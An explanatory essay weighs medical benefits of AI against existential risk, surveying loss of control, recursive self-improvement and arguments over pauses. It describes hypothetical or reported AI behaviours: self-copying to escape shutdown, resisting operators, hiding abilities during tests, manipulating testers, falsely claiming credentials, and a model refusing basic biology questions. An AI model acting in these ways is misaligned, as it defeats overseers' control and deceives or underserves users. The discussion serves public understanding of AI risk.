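# Should commercial development of AI for science and medicine be limited by existential risk concerns?

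## What is being decided, and the terms of the dispute

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their work by arguing that stronger systems may find cures that would take human researchers decades to find. Critics, including some of the scientists who founded the field, answer that systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. They argue that governments should limit the development of such systems even if this delays cures. The two sides disagree about how much a limit would set back medicine and how much it would reduce the danger.

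The same people often express both hope and fear about AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how far the company has automated its own research. The company foresees "enormous good" for science and healthcare, but also a greater risk that people lose control of AI systems. Anthropic has a large financial stake in whether commercial development is limited, because it sells the Claude models and was preparing to offer shares to the public when Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion.

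### Three meanings of "AI for medicine"

A specialised system is an AI built for one kind of task. One such program reads mammograms and marks the areas that look like tumours. Another, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the shape a protein folds into, which helps chemists look for molecules that will bind to it. Neither program can draft a letter or plan a project.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The same model can find a fault in a bank's software, or summarise two hundred papers on kidney disease and suggest an experiment. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

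Superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Nobody has built one, but the largest medical promises depend on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects it to devise cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing; he imagines doctors regrowing an Alzheimer's patient's lost neurons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarises the medical advances Amodei has in mind: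 prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and the elimination of most cancers.

People on both sides switch between these meanings. An advocate changes the subject by citing a good mammogram trial as a reason to build superintelligence, as does a critic who brings up human extinction when a clinic wants to buy a mammogram reader. There is a separate dispute about how many of the hoped-for medical advances need frontier models.

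### What the critics fear

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not be an existential catastrophe. A virus that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

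The usual account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one small experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to fetch a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old place. Getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same rewards during training, so the researchers could not tell which the agent had learned until they moved the coin.

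Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself onto rented servers in another country, where the copy keeps running after the developer switches off the original. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish control from alignment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI). A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too, for example if its developer runs it on an isolated computer and checks all its output.

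In theory, even a system designed to look for drugs might resist its operators, because it cannot find the drug once someone has switched it off. It might also seek more computers to speed the search. Staying switched on and gathering resources are useful steps toward almost any aim, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to take them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It requires only an aim and enough skill at planning, not malice or consciousness.

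People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. A hospital network might let software take over its staffing, then its purchasing, then its triage, until no employee knew how to run the place without it. Uuk and colleagues set such "passive" cases aside and study systems that actively resist oversight. They also cite a severity scale from Stix and colleagues, which runs from small deviations that operators can easily end, to serious harm that people can still interrupt, to serious harm that is very hard to interrupt. Loss of control becomes an existential matter only at the top of that scale.

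Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a small present-day example, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

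That is still some way from a system that designs its own successor. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but also that people remain better at choosing which problems to work on and that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Salvaggio calls the concept speculative. He points to a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in about two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check how reliable the estimate is.

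Rapid self-improvement by AI systems matters to the argument about limits mainly because it might leave little time between the first clear sign of danger and the point at which nobody could act on it. Several AI pioneers gave that warning in September 2026, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

### Limits, from mild to severe

"Limiting AI" can mean anything from an extra round of testing to a worldwide ban. The table lists five kinds of limit and how each would affect a cancer research laboratory that uses a frontier model.

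| Limit | What the developer would do | What the laboratory would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Check each new model for dangerous abilities before selling it | A wait before each new model |
| Tiered access | Release a model with safeguards to everyone, and with fewer safeguards to vetted users | An application to fill in, and refusals of some biology questions until the developer approves it |
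| Pacing | Raise capability more slowly, so that safety work can keep up | Later or smaller improvements |
| Ban on superintelligence only | Stop short of systems that far exceed people at almost all mental work | Nothing today, but no cures from superintelligence while the ban lasts |
| Halt to all frontier training | Train no new frontier models | The model it already has, and no better one |

A moratorium is a ban or halt that lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The 2023 open letter on AI proposed the first kind, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

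Amodei's position is near the top of the table. He wants rules that are simple and "surgical", because government action can destroy economic value and backfire, though he thinks there is a decent chance that stronger evidence of danger will eventually justify much more intervention. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence, want stricter limits than any in the table. By Bostrom's account, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and even research into better algorithms.

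A pause stops training, a slowdown continues it at a lower speed, and preparing for a slowdown does not change the current pace. Loose wording can blur these categories. Fortune described Anthropic's June 2026 publication as urging an industry-wide pause, while *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described it as asking laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors.

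Supporting one limit does not commit anyone to supporting another. When a hospital is deciding whether to buy a scan-reading tool, the head of radiology may insist on strict tests first, because a bad tool misses tumours, and still think a ban on superintelligence foolish. Her colleague may support that ban, and even a halt to all frontier training, and still approve the purchase. His position is consistent because the tool reads scans, and no version of it will design its own successor or copy itself to a server abroad. If the tool were built on a frontier model, though, a halt to frontier training would stop development of that part of the product, and he would have to weigh that against his reasons for supporting the halt.

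### Why the question concerns commercial development

Nobody trains a frontier model for medicine alone. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers are spending far more on data centres. Customers who use the models to write software and draft office documents cover much of this cost, and scientists use the same models on the same computers. A limit that cut commercial revenue would therefore affect scientific uses too, so companies have some basis for arguing that limiting their business also limits research.

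The shared model is also a problem for the other side of the argument, because a government cannot easily permit a general model's medical abilities and forbid the rest. The ability to plan a long series of experiments is much the same as the ability to plan anything else. A medical exemption would therefore be very hard to write for frontier models, though it would be simple for systems that read mammograms.

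Commercial development also includes work that no customer sees. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview inside the company before its release. Recursive self-improvement, if it happens, would begin in such internal use, so tests before release would come too late to catch it. A rule meant to address that danger would have to regulate a company's internal research, which is much more intrusive than inspecting a product.

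### Whose interests count

People who agree on every fact about AI and medicine can still disagree about limits because they disagree about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on our choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the person-affecting intuition to Derek Parfit, who described it as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson, whose version was that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

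In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a donor with $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity would save one child, who would live another 70 years. Giving it to a charity that works against nuclear war would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. Thornley supposes that survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, so the second donation would add ten expected lives, or 700 years, compared with the child's 70. An impersonal view that adds up well-being favours the nuclear-war charity. On a person-affecting view, the donor may reply that the child already exists, whereas nearly all of those future people need never exist.

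The same split appears when safety requires delay. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying superintelligence by ten years would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in those ten years. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in a decade. One per cent of the eight billion people now alive is 80 million, so if only they count, the delay loses far more lives than it is expected to save. If Thornley's hundred quadrillion future lives also count, the expected lives saved outnumber those lost by more than a million to one. But if the same delay lowered the risk by ten points, it would save an expected 800 million people alive today, and even the person-affecting view would favour it.

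Person-affecting views differ about who is "extra". Under presentism, all future people are extra, while under necessitarianism, only those whose existence depends on our choice are. A girl who will be born next spring whatever governments decide about AI therefore counts in full under necessitarianism. Bostrom's paper takes the interests of existing people as its standard and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the paper, finds that choice very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier writing on the far future helped found longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously to what we should do now.

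Both views have implications that are hard to accept. A decision as large as whether to build superintelligence would change who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after some generations almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were poor but still worth living, a strict person-affecting view would imply that the decision had wronged none of them, which most people find hard to believe. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Total utilitarianism, the best-known impersonal theory, ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being and can require terrible sacrifices for people who may never exist. Thornley, who on balance prefers impersonal views, calculates that it could oblige everyone now alive to accept a life barely worth living in return for an eight-in-ten-million increase in the chance of a long and good future. Some philosophers give weight to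 both kinds of value, but they must then decide how much weight each should get.

### Two questions of fact

The moral disagreement rests partly on two questions that evidence could in principle settle. The first is how large the medical benefit of further AI development would be, and how soon it would arrive. Hospitals can already buy AI that reads scans, but the end of most cancers is still a forecast. Even Amodei accepts that the speed of physical processes may limit what powerful AI can do. A drug trial, for example, has to wait to see whether patients recover, however quickly a computer proposed the drug.

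The dispute also depends on how much a given limit would reduce the danger, which the size of the danger alone does not settle. If one country adopts a limit and its rivals ignore it, the limit may only change who builds the system. A pause without progress in safety research postpones the risk without reducing it. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. But a pause that gave researchers time to learn how to correct a misaligned system could be worth many years of delay.

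## Moral arguments that the danger outweighs any benefit

Some critics hold that no medical benefit, however large, could justify the way companies now develop frontier models. They give four main reasons: extinction would destroy an enormous future, nobody has agreed to run the risk, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, and a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone before it produced any cures. These reasons depend on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

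### Future generations

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued for the overriding importance of survival. He began with what would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people living about a century each, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

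That looks like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded the opposite, because a delay costs only some of those lives and extinction costs all of them. In outline:

1. The value of the future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who will ever live, whenever they live.
2. If humanity survives, its future could last for billions of years.
3. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.
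4. Therefore even a small reduction in existential risk is worth more than the delay needed to achieve it.

Suppose the future would last a billion years and go equally well throughout. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of 10 million years, or one per cent of that time. More exactly, if a delay raises the chance of survival from *p* to *p* + 0.01 and the future would last *T* years, the delay is worthwhile if it is shorter than 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01). This limit is at least 0.01*T*, because *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom put the acceptable delay at "over 10 million years", far longer than another thirty years' wait for a cancer cure.

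Bostrom showed in the same paper that the result depends on the impersonal view. If only existing people count, extinction would deprive each of them of perhaps 40 years of life. He thought a loss of that size comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. He added that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, in which case a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety. His 2026 paper on timing develops this second argument.

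Bostrom also gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today, and his result depends heavily on this assumption. If we instead valued each year 1% less than the year before, an endless future would be worth only about a hundred present years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of a year or two rather than ten million years. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting, since an illness hurts just as much if it happens later.

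Some critics deny that the lost lives are a loss to anyone. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) points out that people who never exist are not wronged by not existing. A defender of the impersonal view can accept this and reply that an outcome may be worse without wronging anybody. The nonidentity problem partly supports that reply.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* raises a different objection. If AI systems replaced humanity, the death of eight billion people would be an absolute disaster, but intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe, so the waste would not be astronomical in Bostrom's sense. The objection therefore depends on whether the AI systems' lives would have any value. If they felt nothing and cared about nothing worth caring about, the universe would be as empty as if nobody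 had left Earth. Nobody currently knows how to determine whether their lives would have value.

This reasoning does not support a permanent ban, even for a convinced longtermist. A civilisation that never developed the technology to leave Earth would lose nearly all the value Bostrom counts. His argument justifies delay only while delay lowers the total risk, including the risk from wars and engineered pandemics, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help to prevent.

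### Consent

Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but now considers it an "impractical detour". He sees no need to argue about people living a million years from now if AI may kill everyone alive by 2030. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins instead with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you decline.

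Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint: nobody knows the probability of disaster from an AI model, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask.

The comparison of stakes is the weakest of these, because the benefit grows along with the harm. If the passengers would otherwise live another 40 years, a 1% chance of death takes almost five months off each one's expected life in return for five minutes. If AI gave everyone alive one extra healthy year on average, the same 1% risk would be worth taking by that measure. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, because a driver who jumps at those odds also lands safely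 99 times in 100.

Häggström's point about asking survives this arithmetic. It amounts to the following argument:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement.
2. Companies that develop ever stronger AI expose everyone alive to such a risk.
3. They have not obtained everyone's agreement, or even sought it.
4. Therefore they act wrongly, even if the venture happens to turn out well.

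It is hard to say whose agreement would be enough. A surgeon needs the patient's consent and cannot operate if the patient refuses. Häggström accepts that this rule cannot govern large engineering projects. If each person on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affected many people, and the technological progress behind today's wealth would have been impossible. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker than a veto should not be called "informed consent", because individuals cannot opt out.

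Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, which he would seek through elections where AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his 2026 essay, he sets the minimum at a "solid majority of the world's population" and says requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. He would want a vote even if extinction were impossible, since success would also transform work and much else in people's lives.

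Supporters of faster development answer that doing nothing also imposes deaths without consent, since a man with pancreatic cancer never agreed to wait while researchers made AI safer. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" of disease or old age.

But a surgical patient chooses to take the risk, while a company that builds superintelligence imposes it on everyone, including healthy twenty-year-olds and people who have refused. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and disease would kill the cancer patient whether or not OpenAI existed. That distinction gives less support to a government ban on the research, because a ban is itself an act and may stop willing scientists from helping willing patients.

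The consent argument concerns who may decide. A vote would give the cancer patient and the healthy twenty-year-old an equal say, though one of them would have to live with a choice he opposed. If a well-informed majority of humanity voted to accept a 5% risk of extinction in exchange for an end to most disease, the vote would meet Häggström's condition, and he would need another reason to object.

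Häggström thinks the risk of extinction from AI is far too high. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not state his own figure, but judges the present risk to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

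### Irreversibility

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from their failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the part that cracked and the manufacturer redesigns it. This method requires survivors who can change the design. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do that, so developers would have to make the first sufficiently dangerous system safe without learning from the failure of an earlier one.

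The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) supports slowing innovation, although this will be difficult practically and politically. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) goes further, arguing that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calling for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

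Häggström finds one earlier case in which people knowingly took such a chance. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely. The test went ahead, though their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and that researchers needed to do more to understand the risk.

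The physicists had equations for the reaction they feared, and there are statistics on past asteroid impacts. Yudkowsky, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, observes that neither exists for AI. Developers rely mainly on tests, which Häggström thinks are inadequate. No finite set of tests covers every situation that will arise once millions of people use a model. A model that detects a test may hide its abilities, and researchers have already produced mild versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. Testing also requires running the model, so a system skilled at manipulation would have a chance to manipulate the staff testing it for that skill.

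The main objection is that AI will not arrive in one irreversible step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a rival species. If AI develops that way, people will be able to learn from many small failures. A hospital that finds its triage software ranking patients wrongly can switch it off and report the fault. In his paper, Bostrom also accepts that there may be no single moment when someone "launches" superintelligence.

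This would be a good answer if lessons from weak systems held for strong ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who now leads research at the AI safety non-profit Resolution, doubts they will. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Reed, 2026), he predicted a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Methods that rely on people checking a model's work could then fail, because people would no longer understand it. In an October 2026 *TIME* article, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he argued that researchers probably won't resolve their main disagreements about AI safety until it is too late to change course.

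Irving could be wrong about the phase shift, and a slow approach to superintelligence would leave more chances to notice and repair mistakes. The irreversibility argument establishes that the burden of proof should lie with developers, who should have to show that a dangerous system is safe before running it. But it doesn't require avoiding every risk. Häggström notes that crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War, yet people still cross streets. Irreversibility makes a given probability of disaster much more serious, but someone still has to estimate that probability.

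### Near-certain doom

Yudkowsky and Soares think the probability is so high that there is nothing to weigh. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, in which case no patient would live to receive its cures. The two men also helped to write a shorter statement of the case, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main steps are:

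1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. Therefore, if researchers build one with present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

Someone who cares only about people alive today can accept every step of this argument, and its conclusion does not depend on how anyone votes. This makes it the most sweeping of the four arguments and the most vulnerable to contrary evidence.

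Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as evidence that AI ability is not capped at the human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a favorable example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it does show that human skill is not a natural limit.

The claim about wrong goals rests partly on a comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites that usually led them to pass on their genes, but their descendants invented contraception. In the same way, an AI system might acquire drives that produce the intended behavior only during training, like those of the coin-fetching agent. Such a system could kill people without hating them, just as a company that floods a valley for a dam kills the animals there without wishing them harm. Soares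 told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Doubts about the four premises add up quickly. A reader who gives each one a 90% chance, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 66%. At 70% each, the figure falls to 24%. The premise about goals attracts most of the doubt because developers, unlike evolution, choose the training material, watch how a model behaves and train it again when it misbehaves. Soares's interviewer made the related point that today's chatbots mostly seem to be trying to help. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers correct only the behaviour they see, and that a weak system that acts helpfully could have many different underlying goals.

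Amodei dismisses this style of reasoning, arguing that people who do not build AI systems every day fail to appreciate "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". Häggström replies that nobody denied the complications, and that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him why the predictions will fail, and in humanity's favour, he should give the reasons. That is a fair demand, but Yudkowsky and Soares should also justify their prediction. They claim near-certainty about systems that nobody has built, so they need to show more than that disaster is possible.

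People can reject the certainty of extinction argued for in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still support limits on AI. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, but wrote in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having the option to slow AI development in future will be "extremely valuable". Even a 24% chance of extinction would be far above any risk that regulators accept from a power station or a vaccine.

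### Deciding on guessed probabilities

Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he is "not claiming precision". He uses the number to convey that several basic questions about AI remain open, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He wants developers to pause now.

Other experts' estimates are no firmer. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. The two figures may refer to different periods, but a fivefold gap between one expert's estimates suggests that neither is a measurement.

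The scholarly literature does not supply the missing data. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, along with speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They want regulators to study how institutions use AI before worrying about the worst imaginable outcome. Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only indexed journals, so it missed later experiments and most of the books and online essays where the main arguments appear. Weak support for high estimates of the risk is also not evidence that the risk is low.

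Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, thinks the exact level of existential risk matters little. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports a lecture in which he declined to give a figure and said that, whether the probability is 5%, 50% or 90%, the danger is plausible enough that "we need to be prepared for" it. This is a convincing argument for preparation, such as research into how models work, which is worth having at any of those odds. Henry concedes that the odds should affect how much to spend.

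Estimates of extinction risk matter greatly in judging a long halt. The imaginary ten-year delay would lead to 620 million deaths, nearly 8% of everyone alive. If the risk of extinction is 5%, removing it completely would not offset those deaths among existing people. If the risk is 50%, removing about a sixth of it would be enough. Christiano's range therefore includes both risks at which such a halt would be a terrible mistake on the person-affecting view and risks at which it would be clearly worthwhile.

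Waiting for scientists to agree also carries risk. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) recalls that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and that scientific consensus took roughly another eighty years. Cotra worries about existential risk from AI, but she is more sympathetic than most people who share her worry to the claim that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. Strict standards of evidence protect the public from experts' biases and interests, but meeting them takes time, and if Irving is right about the next two to ten years, it will take too long here.

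### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opposes rapid AI development, although arguments that patients cannot wait usually assume that patients want speed. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. One in four carriers of the mutation will have had breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. In June 2026, aged 35, Pierson published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic, a few weeks after surgeons had removed her ovaries. Amodei, who mentored her early in her career, has since predicted that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95%.

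Pierson still hopes for delays. She expects AI to contribute to a cure, but not soon enough to bet her life on it. Data on cancer are finite, trials take years, and no one is allowed to experiment freely on patients, whereas a chess program can play itself without limit and the exact reason for each loss can be found. She also thinks researchers have barely begun to take advantage of the tools they already have, including AlphaFold and the chatbots that now help her students analyse medical data.

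She says that if curing cancer were the only effect of more powerful AI, she would cheer for it. She objects to everything else that comes with it, at a speed no institution can handle. She cites the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Fearing that someone might use it to develop biological weapons, the company at first blocked most basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

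Delay could harm Pierson too, so she is not risking only other people's lives. But she is making one person's choice, and accepting a risk of cancer for herself does not mean accepting it for a stranger whose tumour has already spread. Her reasoning also depends on the forecast that cures will come slowly in any case. If she believed that a superintelligence would end cancer in three years, she and anyone who now agrees with her would face a much harder decision.

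### Attention and present harms

Jecker and fellow bioethicists object more to the prominence of these arguments than to their content. They argue that dramatic talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming today. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. In another case, when asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, the model claimed to have a master's degree in public health and some personal experience of the disease. They also see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further, calling the extinction story one that the industry has imposed.

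The suspicion is reasonable when the speaker runs an AI company, but it does not apply to Häggström or Pierson, who are academics arguing against the industry's plans. Jecker and colleagues also do not measure how much attention one concern takes from the other. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) repeats Aaronson's observation that the two camps "despise each other". Yet a regulator with the power to inspect a model before release could test it for both racial bias in diagnosis and help with biological weapons. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines the two concerns when it asks why private companies should have such power over the human future.

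Jecker and colleagues also find it inconsistent to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence. Someone who fears AI can accept this criticism and ask for more action on all four. The assumption needs more support than they give it, since a drug-resistant infection could kill millions without coming close to killing everyone.

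Jecker and colleagues also object that talk of extinction leaves out "X-Benefits", the very large benefits that AI might bring, which they think are at least as likely as the catastrophe. They argue that halting or slowing development would deprive people of these benefits. Their examples include AlphaFold and two antibiotics found with the help of AI, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. These examples all involve specialised systems, which a ban on superintelligence would not restrict. Jecker and colleagues anticipate this reply and doubt that anyone could tell in practice which research is dangerous. That doubt is justified for frontier models, but much less so for specialised systems like these.

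## Moral arguments from the cost of delay

If stronger AI would cure diseases, slowing it down means that some people will die who could have lived. *The costs of caution* (2023), by the journalist Kelsey Piper, gives one of the fullest accounts of this harm, although Piper favours slowing down. When campaigners were calling for a moratorium that year, a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected that people with a terminal illness could not wait for it to end, and Piper thought his objection deserved serious consideration.

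About 150,000 people die every day, and Piper considers nearly all of those deaths preventable, in some sense, with sufficiently advanced medicine. Five million families a year lose a child under five. Tens of thousands of scientists and engineers now work on problems like these. If AI systems could do the same work, she expects the world could have hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, each far more capable than the best human scientist. She argues that anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then think there is a good chance of a cure within years of such systems arriving.

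More researchers would not speed up every step of getting medicines to patients. Scientists designed the first covid vaccines quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took much longer. Many of the children in Piper's figure die of pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria, for which cheap treatments already exist. A superintelligence might plan the delivery of these treatments better, but somebody would still have to pay for it.

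Piper's grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted developers to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. She also criticised people on her own side who ask why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. An AI able to kill everyone would probably also be able to do a great deal for medicine, so critics who warn of that danger cannot ignore the medical benefits. However, an AI might be able to cause mass death years before it had cured much, because new treatments need clinical trials and an engineered virus does not.

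### Slowing AI as a form of killing

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). He called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. His firm was still promoting the manifesto in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 conversation between its two founders.

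TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces the manifesto's examples of preventable deaths, which are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. A ban on superintelligence would not affect a specialised system that prevents car crashes. The manifesto's objection to "any" slowdown is also far too broad. It would apply to a one-week test of whether a new model helps people to build a pathogen, even if the test prevented more deaths than the delay caused. A writer at 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. That criticism is fair where people object only to particular uses of AI, but some campaigners do want to stop frontier development altogether, and Andreessen's charge does address their position.

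### Who speaks for patients

Investors and essayists have argued on patients' behalf against delaying AI. Several publications from 2026 address narrower questions that are closer to the concerns of hospitals and laboratories. Stinson's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, argues that slowing AI in healthcare risks harming patients. The column is about medical AI, and a ban on superintelligence would still allow much of it.

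Research funders are investing in AI for biology. Biohub, a research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, raised $1.8 billion for AI-powered "virtual biology", according to pharmaphorum's *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026). Zuckerberg's company Meta also develops AI. The investment shows that Biohub's backers believe AI will help biology, but it gives little indication of whether they would accept limits on general-purpose models.

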